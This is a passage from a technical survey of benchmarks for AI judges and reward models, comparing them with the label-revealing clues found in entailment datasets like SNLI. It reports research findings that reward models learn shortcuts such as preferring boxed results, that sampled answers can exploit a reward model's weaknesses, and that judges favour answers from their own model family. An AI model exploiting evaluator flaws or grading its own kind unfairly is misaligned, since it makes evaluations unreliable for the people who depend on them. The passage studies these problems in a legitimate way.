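But the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote the answers. To test this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs seem somewhat harder in general. But most of Claude's drop probably comes from judging its own answers.

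Automatic marking created another possible clue. The instructions for the knowledge questions were to give the letter of the answer five times in a row. In a question about jaw muscles, GPT-4o chose the right option but typed "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", and the program marked it wrong. A judge comparing that answer with another could have spotted the "wrong" one from the typo. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well, and discarded those where its mark differed from the program's.

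Prompted judges see each JudgeBench pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A prompted judge that guesses independently each time, without declaring ties, therefore picks the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Tan and colleagues give the random baseline as 50%, which is right for reward models because they score each answer separately. The scoring rule for prompted judges helps explain why several models trained specifically as judges scored below 50%. One of them, JudgeLM-7B, gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of the pairs.

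### Real votes and natural mistakes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human votes with answers that a program can check. They avoided planted errors because these may not resemble the errors models make on their own. They also avoided labels from language models and from small groups of experts, which could build those labellers' preferences into the test.

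PPE has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues' public arena for anonymous chatbots. In these votes, 6,120 people judged answers from 20 models. The prompts cover more than 121 languages, although over half are in English.

Each Arena pair has one vote, while each SNLI test item has five. A single vote can reflect one person's taste or a careless click, so Frick and colleagues rely on having many voters to average these out. They can also collect a new set of pairs whenever the old one leaks into training data or new models make it outdated.

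For the checkable half, the researchers took prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. Each of four models answered its prompts 32 times. The researchers discarded prompts where the answers were all right or all wrong and, with some exceptions, those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. The lower limit removes many cases where a model guessed the right letter on a multiple-choice question through nonsensical reasoning. The filtering left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

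With 32 answers per prompt, researchers can imitate best-of-N sampling. They have a reward model score a small random sample of the answers, check whether the highest-scoring one is correct, and repeat this with larger samples. If the reward model is reliable, its highest-scoring answer should be correct more often as the sample grows. If accuracy falls instead, some of the extra answers probably exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Prompted judges can't easily compare 32 answers at once, so Frick and colleagues also made five pairs from each prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

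Malik and colleagues see a risk in building reward model benchmarks with prompts from well-known tests. Developers also use those tests to evaluate the models they train with a reward model, so an apparent link between the reward model's score and the trained model's performance could come partly from the fact that the two tests overlap.

### RewardBench 2

To reduce this risk, Malik and colleagues looked for prompts that nobody had used in a test before. About 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that the WildChat project collected, with consent, from people using chatbots. The researchers compared their prompts with those in twenty common tests and made sure that none overlapped.

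Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, which leaves a wider gap between chance and a perfect score than a choice between two answers would. The answers come from 20 models, partly because reward models tend to give higher scores to text from the model they were built on. The source of the labels varies by domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Basis of the label |
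|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural mistakes, or instructions to add subtle errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Natural failures to meet a constraint | A program, plus a manual check |
| Maths | 183 | Natural mistakes | Majority vote among models' answers, plus a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Natural or prompted compliance with requests a model should decline | GPT-4o using written rules, plus a manual check |
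| Focus | 495 | Answers to an altered prompt (system-prompt variation) | The way each answer was produced |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the researchers with AI help | A manual check |

For factuality, GPT-4o first labeled the answers accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then assembled groups of four, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each. The researchers discarded the groups where its choice disagreed with GPT-4o's label, about 30% of the total. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a program's check of a fixed rule.

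The factuality domain also gives some support to Frick and colleagues' worry about planted errors. In trials of different versions of the domain, reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were natural mistakes. Malik and colleagues still included prompted errors, because using only natural ones would have left them with fewer items.

In the instruction-following domain, a prompt might ask for an answer without the letter u. A program can easily check whether an answer obeys that rule, but not whether a poor answer that obeys it is better than an excellent one that breaks it. To keep quality roughly equal, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. The researchers also dropped very strict rules, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them made the answers worse.

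The maths labels needed more human work. Several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the provisional solution. Llama 3.1 8B then compared every answer with that solution. Differences in rounding, units and wording still caused mistakes, so the researchers checked every item themselves.

The safety domain adapts prompts and rules from CoCoNot, an earlier dataset on when models should decline requests. Malik and colleagues left out some categories where people disagree about what a model should do, such as requests that treat the model as human. This makes the labels easier to defend, but the domain then tests fewer cases where a judge's own policy would matter.

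Focus comes closest to SNLI's method. A language model slightly rewrites a user's question, and models' answers to the altered version serve as the rejected answers to the original. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers cover its environmental effects, its influence on postwar relations and changes in American public opinion. These topics are related, but none of the answers addresses the question. Malik and colleagues checked that the method worked but did not check every item.

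Ties contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should also be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a model's scores for right answers range from 5 for "red" to 4 for "violet", and its highest score for a wrong answer is 3.5. The model meets the first requirement but not the second, because the right answers differ by 1 point while "violet" beats the wrong answer by only 0.5.

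The six domains count equally in the final score, so each Ties question weighs almost five times as much as a Focus question.

### How this compares with SNLI

Premise 1 holds for only part of this material. The closest parallels to SNLI's sentences written to order are RM-Bench's planted errors and two parts of RewardBench 2, the Focus domain and the prompted errors in Factuality, which together make up about 40% of that benchmark. In JudgeBench, the checkable half of PPE and RewardBench 2's maths domain, models tried to answer the question, and their answers were labelled afterwards.

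Natural answers can still contain clues to which is correct, as word overlap was in the first RTE set. Correct and incorrect answers from one model might differ in ways unrelated to the reasoning. For example, a wrong solution might ramble more.

Like SNLI's validation, most of the checks confirm which answer is better, but not whether a judge has to read the prompt to identify it. RM-Bench and JudgeBench do more than SNLI did. Their designers expected that length and formatting might give away the better answer and designed the answers with that in mind, but this doesn't protect against clues they didn't anticipate.

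These sets aren't fully independent, because many share sources. RewardBench includes material from MT-Bench, RM-Bench draws on many of RewardBench's sources, and JudgeBench and PPE both use questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. But shared prompts can't fully explain why the sets rank models so similarly. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts. However, some of those models were deliberately made bad by training on reversed preferences, and including them raises the correlation.

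| Set | Who wrote the text | Who or what labelled it | Score from guessing | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers, with hypotheses written for a given label | The writer and four other workers | About a third | Majority vote on test items |
| MT-Bench | Researchers (questions) and six models (answers) | 58 people, mostly graduate students | 50% without ties, 33% with them | Both answer orders for GPT-4 |
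| RewardBench | Authors of older tests, various models and some people | The source of each answer, then a manual check | 50% | Similar average lengths in one subset |
| RM-Bench | Authors of older tests (prompts) and mainly GPT-4o (answers) | Annotators, unit tests and known solutions | 50% | Three styles of every answer |
| JudgeBench | Authors of older tests (questions) and GPT-4o (answers) | Known solutions, with a second check by a model for most items | 50%, or 25% when guessing separately in each order | One author per pair, both orders, removal of format errors |
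| PPE | Arena users and authors of older tests (prompts), various models (answers) | One user's vote or an automatic check | 50% on pairs | No planted errors, votes that can be collected again |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly chatbot users (prompts) and 20 models (answers) | Programs, people or language models, depending on the domain | 25% outside Ties | Mostly unseen prompts, three wrong answers, many different models |

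## Clues in the examples that give away the label

Researchers can test whether a benchmark gives away its labels by hiding part of each example. In 2018, two groups hid the premises of entailment items and found that simple models still did much better than guessing. The evidence on judge benchmarks is patchier and harder to interpret, partly because an answer can contain a real mistake that is visible without the prompt.

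### Artifacts, shortcuts and contamination

An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that results from how people made it and makes the label predictable without the intended reasoning. In SNLI, for example, the word "nobody" in a hypothesis strongly suggests a contradiction. A shortcut is a rule a model uses, such as calling every hypothesis with "nobody" a contradiction, that works on the benchmark but fails where the artifact is absent. A model may not exploit an artifact in a dataset, and it may use a shortcut it learned from other data.

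Contamination is an overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data, which may let the model memorise the labels. To tell this apart from a shortcut, researchers can make new items by the same procedure. Memorised labels don't help with new items, so a model that relied on them should score lower. A model that uses a shortcut should do about as well as before, because the new items contain the same artifact. Fresh test data made this way therefore fixes contamination but not artifacts.

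The usual test for artifacts is a partial-input baseline, a model given only part of each example. For entailment it gets the hypothesis, and for a preference pair it would get the two answers without the prompt. If the baseline beats chance, that part carries some information about the label, though the information can't be identified from the score alone.

### What the hypotheses gave away

Gururangan and colleagues scored 67.0% on SNLI without the premises using fastText, a crude off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones. Always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Corrected for that baseline, the scores are 0.29 and 0.26, compared with 0.50 on SNLI. MultiNLI's more varied premises seem to have weakened the clues without removing them.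 The two MultiNLI scores are close, as one would expect if the workers wrote hypotheses in much the same way for every genre.

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Dividing top and bottom by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

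PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly across them has a PMI of log 1, or 0, with each label. If 80% of a word's uses are in contradictions, its PMI with that label is log(0.8 × 3), or 0.88 in natural logarithms. A word that occurs with only one label has the maximum PMI with it, log 3, or 1.10.

A rare word can reach the maximum PMI by chance, so the researchers added 100 to every count before calculating. A word that appears ten times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 110, 100 and 100 across the three labels, and its PMI drops to about 0.06. A word that appears 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 1.04. The words at the top of the lists suggest how workers approached the task.

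| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "some" | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose |
| Contradicted | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Negate the caption, or name something incompatible with it |

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed sentence says that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction says she is not taking money for them. Each sentence is a reasonable response to the instructions, but a worker with many captions to get through will probably reuse the same methods. For example, "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and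 "cat" can contradict the captions of the many photos that show dogs.

A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often made entailed sentences by deleting words from the caption.

The classifier's 67% accuracy comes from many small clues. Each of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of them, so the problem is hard to fix by banning words.

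Nobody watched the workers write, so the account of their habits is inferred from the finished sentences. The 2020 trial of other collection methods supports this account, because the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared when annotators edited premises instead.

### How much the clues helped entailment models

To see whether full models also relied on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "Easy" items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" items, which it got wrong. They retrained three leading systems on the original training data and scored them on each part. The best of the three scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7% on its Hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched genres, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

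The researchers correctly concluded that most of the systems' success came from Easy items, but these make up two thirds of SNLI's test set, so any decent model would get most of its right answers there. The gap of about 21 points between Easy and Hard items is better evidence that the systems relied on clues. Some of that gap may reflect ordinary difficulty, since a pair with an unusual hypothesis could also be harder to judge.

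The Hard set contains only items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a system that copied the classifier's choices would score zero on it. The system scored 72.7%, so it was doing a good deal more than using the clues. It had learned something about entailment, though less than its headline accuracy suggested.

Deleting the Easy items from the training data might not help. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels instead. Models also learn useful facts from Easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem is how often each kind of example appears. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong, and they suggest balancing the clues across labels.

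### Ten datasets, with and without sentences written to order

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* tests whether the problem is specific to sentences written for a given label. It adapts a neural network that had done well on SNLI to read only hypotheses and trains it on ten datasets. The table gives the results for the six on which the network did better than always guessing the most common label.

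| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers, for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 0.53 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Workers, for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% | 0.31 |
| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 0.61 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 60.0% | 66.6% | 0.16 |
| JOCI | Generated automatically | 57.3% | 62.6% | 0.13 |
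| FN+ | Automatic word substitution | 57.5% | 61.1% | 0.09 |

The largest relative gain is on SNLI, but by the corrected scores the worst case is SPR, whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result from systems that read both sentences (80.6%). This weakens the case that writing hypotheses to fit a label caused the problem. Other ways of building a dataset can also let a model predict the label from only one of the two texts. This matters for judge benchmarks because most of their answers were not written to fit a label either.

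But SPR may not be a case of artifacts. Its hypotheses are claims such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone who knows what judges do would guess that this is true without context. The paper distinguishes such background knowledge, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from statistical quirks of the dataset. FN+ probably has more of these quirks. Its makers created false hypotheses by replacing one word in a sentence with another that didn't fit, which produced ungrammatical strings such as "That is the way the system creations".

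The DPR dataset gave the opposite result. One of its hypotheses states that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. A reader can reject that without the premise, and the researchers expected the way the dataset was built to favour a hypothesis-only model. The model scored 50%, no better than guessing, presumably because it lacked the background knowledge to reject such statements. So a partial-input score depends on the baseline model's background knowledge as well as on the data, and a model with more of that knowledge might have scored well.

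A hypothesis-only model also can't detect clues that involve both sentences. It learned nothing useful on SICK, yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found word overlap between the two sentences highly predictive of SICK's labels. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model that sees both sentences could exploit this pattern without understanding either.

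### Format and length as clues in judge benchmarks

The Story Cloze task, from the same period, looked more like a preference pair. A model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* reports that in 2017 Schwartz and colleagues got the best result at the time with a simple classifier that used the writing style of the endings and not the story.

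RewardBench's maths items had a similar weakness. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that the chosen solution in every item put its final result in a box, while the rejected one put it under the heading "# Answer". In one geometry item, the chosen solution ends with a boxed 76° and the rejected one with "# Answer" and 90. A program that looked only for the box would score 100% on these items. The formats probably differ because people wrote the chosen solutions and a model wrote the rejected ones.

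Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, so that the right solution had the heading and the wrong one had the box. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. To interpret the drop, suppose a reward model decides a share s of the pairs by format alone and judges the rest with accuracy a, whatever the format. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)a before the swap and (1 − s)a after it, so the drop equals s. With scores of 95% and 73%, s is 0.22 and a is 0.73 / 0.78, or about 0.94. On this reading, the reward model decided about a fifth of the pairs by format and was still good at judging the others.

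This is the clearest known artifact in a judge benchmark, and the experiment also identifies the shortcut, a preference for boxed results. Boxed results are common in worked maths solutions, so the reward models could easily have learned this preference from data other than RewardBench. The benchmark then happened to reward it.

A more dramatic result comes from RM-Bench, but it is easy to misread. *JudgeProfile* lists prompted judges with arrows between two accuracies. Qwen3.6-27B goes from 80.1% to 99.3%, and Kimi-K3 from 83.6% to 99.7%. One might take the arrows to mean that the judges discovered a clue, or that someone removed one. In fact, the judges themselves stayed the same. The researchers asked each judge to compare the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They then fitted a formula that predicts the benchmark's label from those comparisons:

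P(answer A is better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is a fitted weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The number before the arrow is the accuracy of the judge's own verdicts, and the number after it is the formula's. The researchers fitted the weights on 860 RM-Bench pairs and tested them on another 286. On a test set that small, 99.3% means two mistakes and 99.7% means one.

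The choice of pairs explains most of the jump in the 21 judges' average score, from 65.1% to 94.4%. Of RM-Bench's nine style combinations, *JudgeProfile* uses only the one that pairs a concise correct answer with a detailed, formatted wrong one. The longer answer is correct in only 3.8% of these pairs. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would therefore score about 96%, higher than the 21 judges' average, without reading the prompt or understanding either answer.

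The full set of nine combinations largely cancels out this clue, so the artifact comes from using one combination by itself. The result still shows how quickly a fitted rule can learn a clue when one is available. As a rough comparison, the same procedure lowered average accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.2% to 70.9% and left RewardBench almost unchanged (87.5% to 87.3%). Those sets may have no comparably easy clue among the 87 attributes. The JudgeBench result is weak evidence of that, because the researchers had only 463 pairs on which to fit 87 weights, and the formula may have fitted noise.

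### How much of the input reward models use

Training does little to make a reward model use the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one, and each pair of answers normally appears with only one prompt. A model can therefore do well on such data by learning which answers tend to be chosen, regardless of the prompt.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how much QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, relies on the prompt when scoring answers. They took pairs of answers from two datasets used in its training, replaced each prompt with randomly chosen prompts from the same dataset, and recalculated the gap between the two scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so most of the model's preference came from the answers alone.

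That isn't necessarily a mistake. If someone asks for a cake recipe and receives two essays on tax law, one careful and one incoherent, a judge could reasonably prefer the careful one. A good judge's gap should usually shrink when neither answer fits the question, but it needn't vanish. The test also covers only one reward model, on data it had already seen, so the model may have memorised the winners. The result is evidence of a shortcut or memorisation, not of an artifact in any judge benchmark.

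A second experiment in the same paper is more informative because the correct label depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues copied pairs from a dataset of human preferences and added an instruction to each copied prompt, asking for the shortest or longest possible answer. They chose whichever instruction made the originally rejected answer the better one, and reversed the label. A reward model that read the prompts could learn from both versions. When they trained a small model (1 billion parameters) in the ordinary way on the original and modified pairs together, it averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% when trained on the original pairs alone. It had learned a preference about length and applied it to prompts without a length instruction.

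Yet this habit doesn't seem to raise RewardBench scores. Mao and colleagues also developed a training method that prioritizes pairs on which the model's prompt-free preference is weak or wrong. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average from 72% to 82%. If high scores came mostly from preferences that ignore the prompt, discouraging those preferences should have lowered the average. But the prompt-free habits that a model learns from its training data may differ from the clues in RewardBench, so the higher score doesn't rule out artifacts like the boxed results.

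Reward models may not need the whole answer either. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the opening part of every answer in several training sets, trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the shortened answers, and tested them on the full answers in RewardBench.

| Training set | Whole answers | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 69.9% |
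| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 67.1% |

Training on half of each answer barely lowered the overall score, and for one dataset it raised it. Scores in individual categories changed more. With the Skywork data, the chat score fell from 80.7% to 73.2% while the reasoning score rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. With RLHFlow, the reasoning score rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Models trained on half-answers therefore learned something rather different from models trained on whole ones, even where their average scores are similar.

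The researchers shortened the training answers but not the benchmark's, so the experiment doesn't test whether RewardBench can be solved from the first half of each answer. The result suggests that the openings of answers in common preference data contain most of what a small reward model can learn from those answers. That may include substance as well as style, since an answer that misunderstands the question often does so in its first sentence.

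### Mistakes that are visible without the prompt

An answer-only score above chance does not necessarily indicate an artifact. Suppose a prompt asks for the cost of 17 tickets at £6 each, and the rejected answer contains the line "17 × 6 = 112". A judge can see that this is wrong without knowing the question. If an answer-only model prefers the other answer for this reason, it is doing part of what the benchmark is meant to test.

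A baseline that sees only the answer can use legitimate signs of quality as well as any artifacts. This is less of a problem for entailment, because a label in SNLI describes a relation between two sentences. A caption such as "A man is sleeping" is neither entailed nor contradicted without a premise. Whether an answer is good also depends on the question, but accuracy, clarity and working code are partly properties of the answer itself.

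Reward models seem able to find many mistakes without seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports tests in which reward models picked the best of several solutions to maths problems. Removing the question changed the results only slightly. Replacing it with a question from another problem did much more harm, and in one set of tests the average score fell to 24.0, just below the baseline of 24.8. The paper interprets these results as a sign that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it solves the problem. Deleting a prompt and replacing it are therefore different tests, because a wrong prompt can make a good solution look bad.

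In many pairs, both answers also suit the prompt about equally well. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer, and used its error to measure how well the answer fit the prompt. In 300 preference pairs, including 100 maths and 100 safety pairs from RewardBench 2, the better-fitting answer was the chosen one only about half the time. The measure captures topic and intent rather than correctness, so this result can't show that the prompt is unnecessary. But it suggests that a judge gains little on such pairs from checking whether an answer is on topic.

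Researchers could separate visible mistakes from artifacts by correcting the mistake in the rejected answer and putting a similar one into the chosen answer, leaving everything else unchanged. An answer-only model that detects mistakes would then change its choice, while one that relies on format, length or the author's style would not. Wu and colleagues instead moved the format and left the mistake in place, which works only if someone has already guessed the clue. Moving the mistake would reveal a reliance on other features even if nobody knew what they were.

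Another control is to use each pair of answers twice, with two prompts that reverse which answer is better. For example, the answers could be correct calculations for 17 and 18 tickets, with one prompt for each number. A model that can't see the prompt must choose the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two items right, whatever clues the answers contain. To score above 50%, a model must use the prompt. However, this design excludes mistakes that are wrong under every prompt, which a judge should also be able to catch.

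Nobody appears to have systematically run answer-only baselines on the main judge benchmarks, as the ten-dataset comparison did for entailment. The closest equivalent may be *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which measures how well length alone predicts the human label on eight preference benchmarks (the "surface-confound score"). It also compares 50 judges' verdicts with the predictions of small classifiers trained on the judges' internal activity. The classifiers' advantage over the verdicts was larger on benchmarks where length was more predictive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Because the classifiers are trained on labels, they could be picking up the length clue themselves, although the paper reports that their advantage remains after controlling for surface features. Length is also only one clue, and a length score would have missed the boxed results.

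One part of a fuller baseline would be easy, since anyone can run an existing reward model with the prompt left blank. Training a new answer-only classifier is harder because judge benchmarks are small. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports that hypothesis-only models trained on its small datasets mostly scored near chance, but warns that these results might not be very informative because the models may have had too little data to learn the clues. A classifier trained on part of JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs could easily miss an artifact that a reward model has learned to use from millions of training examples.

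### Whether prompted judges have any way to learn the clues

Unlike entailment models, prompted judges normally aren't trained on examples made in the same way as the test items. An artifact in RewardBench therefore can't inflate a prompted judge's score unless the judge already favours the feature that gives away the label. This is a good reason to expect prompted judges' scores to be less inflated than entailment models' scores were.

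A benchmark's clues can still distort the scores of judges that are prompted rather than trained on it, because judges have preferences of their own, for example for detail or formatting. *JudgeProfile* finds that the more verbose answer tends to be the preferred one in the Nectar dataset but the worse one in the checkable half of PPE. A judge that likes long answers would therefore score higher than it should on Nectar and lower than it should on that half of PPE. On the RM-Bench pairs where the right answer is the concise one, Mistral-Small-24B scored 29.7%, well below chance. Entailment models learned their benchmarks' clues in training, so the clues inflated their scores. For prompted judges, the clues can raise or lower scores, which can change the order of judges on a leaderboard.

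The protection also ends when a developer adjusts a judge using labelled examples from the benchmark or a similar one. The fitted weights on RM-Bench are an extreme case, where 860 pairs were enough to turn a style difference into near-perfect accuracy. Fine-tuned judges and reward models are closer to the old entailment systems, because their training pairs may come from the same kinds of models as the benchmark's, or from similar methods of making wrong answers.

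If trained reward models exploit clues that prompted judges don't, they should do unusually well where a benchmark's construction leaves such clues. RewardBench 2's Focus domain may be such a place, because Malik and colleagues made its wrong answers by having models respond to an altered version of the prompt. Trained reward models often score 96 to 98% there, compared with roughly 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025 used as a prompted judge. The larger model should be at least as good at noticing that an answer is off topic, so the altered prompts may have left traces in the answers' wording that reward models have learned to recognise.

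There are more innocent explanations. Reward models may have been trained on many pairs in which the rejected answer misses the question, which would make them legitimately better at this task. Gemini may have ranked an informative answer to a related question above a dull answer to the right one because it gave more weight to informativeness than to relevance. The judging method may also matter, since a reward model scores each answer separately while a prompted judge may have to compare several at once. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by presenting the same answers with the altered prompt instead of the original, which would make the off-topic answers the right ones. A reward model should then change its choice if it uses the prompt, but not if it relies on a trace in the wording of the answers.

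## Annotators: who writes the examples and how far they agree

The clues in the previous section came mostly from habits that many crowd workers shared. Each writer also has personal habits, which a model can learn separately. The people who label the finished examples sometimes disagree for good reasons and sometimes make mistakes. A leaderboard doesn't separate these problems, because it records only whether a verdict matches the label. A benchmark's makers can guard against personal habits by recruiting new writers for the test set. They can also correct mistaken labels, but when readers disagree for good reasons, there may be no correct label.

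### Models that recognise the writer

A few people often write most of a crowdsourced dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn these annotators' habits. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and on two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA (science facts) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

One experiment added the writer's ID to every example. Another trained BERT without the examples of five minor writers, tested it on those examples, and compared the result with that of a random split of the same size. It did this for five groups of writers per dataset.

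| Dataset | Writers | Change in accuracy from adding the ID | Change on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | +4.2 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | +1.7 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MultiNLI | 380 | +1.6 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The CommonsenseQA gain from adding the annotator's ID could easily be chance (p = 0.12), but the MultiNLI gain, from 82.9% to 84.5%, could not. MultiNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the ID alone gives almost no information about the label. It must help the model interpret a particular worker's wording. For example, one worker might write contradictions by adding "not" and another by naming a different activity.

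BERT could often identify an example's writer without being given the writer's ID. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.76 and 0.91. For the five most productive MultiNLI writers, it was below 0.5.

A model may score low on an unseen writer's examples because it relied on the habits of the writers it trained on, or because the new writer's questions are harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues took each dataset's five most productive writers in turn and moved 10 to 30% of the writer's examples from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. On MultiNLI it barely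 changed, so Geva and colleagues attribute most of the variation there to the difficulty of the examples.

The evidence of writers' personal habits is weakest for the entailment dataset, probably because it has more writers and far more examples. The recommendation to use different writers for training and testing would have done little about the clues in SNLI and MultiNLI, because new writers would probably have shared the habits behind them.

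### When a language model is the writer

In most judge benchmarks, language models now write the examples instead of crowd workers, and sometimes label them too. The judge may therefore come from the same family as the model that wrote the examples, or even be the same model. The entailment benchmarks of the 2010s didn't have this problem.

A judge may rate its own model family's answers highly because they are better, so testing for bias requires independent ratings of the same answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared judges' preferences with those of human annotators and unrelated judges. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and people recorded which answer was better, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related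 model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than the comparison group did. The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7).

The exceptions don't show a consistent preference for the judge's own model family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down slightly.

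Other recent results are mixed on whether judges favor their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges of one another's responses. It reports that judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality across 7,489 decisions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such effect for three families after subtracting human ratings of the same answers. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce.

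*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers in a medical test. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, whether or not the names were hidden. The paper concludes that judges favour their own kind of output without needing to recognise it as theirs. Familiarity may be one reason. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own phrasing has lower perplexity for that model than another model's phrasing does.

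If wording causes the bias, the bias should disappear when the wording doesn't differ. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested a similar prediction. Ten models selected sets of constraints for a story from a shared list, so their choices differed but the wording did not. When the models judged these sets without knowing who had chosen them, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls. But labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Style and attribution therefore both seem able to bias a judge. Attribution may have mattered more here than in the medical test because the sets were matched for quality and contained no prose.

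How much self-preference distorts a benchmark depends on which models wrote the answers in each pair. If one model wrote both, a general liking for that model's style favours neither. A judge can still have trouble spotting its own mistakes, which would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly 20 points lower on JudgeBench pairs made from its own answers. If different models wrote the answers, self-preference can raise a judge's score when a related model wrote the chosen answer and lower it when a related model wrote a rejected one.

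A judge benefits more reliably when a related model labels the examples. If a model mislabels 5% of a set, a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%, while one that makes none scores 95%. This risk applies to RewardBench 2's factuality domain, where the labels depend on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Honest disagreement about entailment

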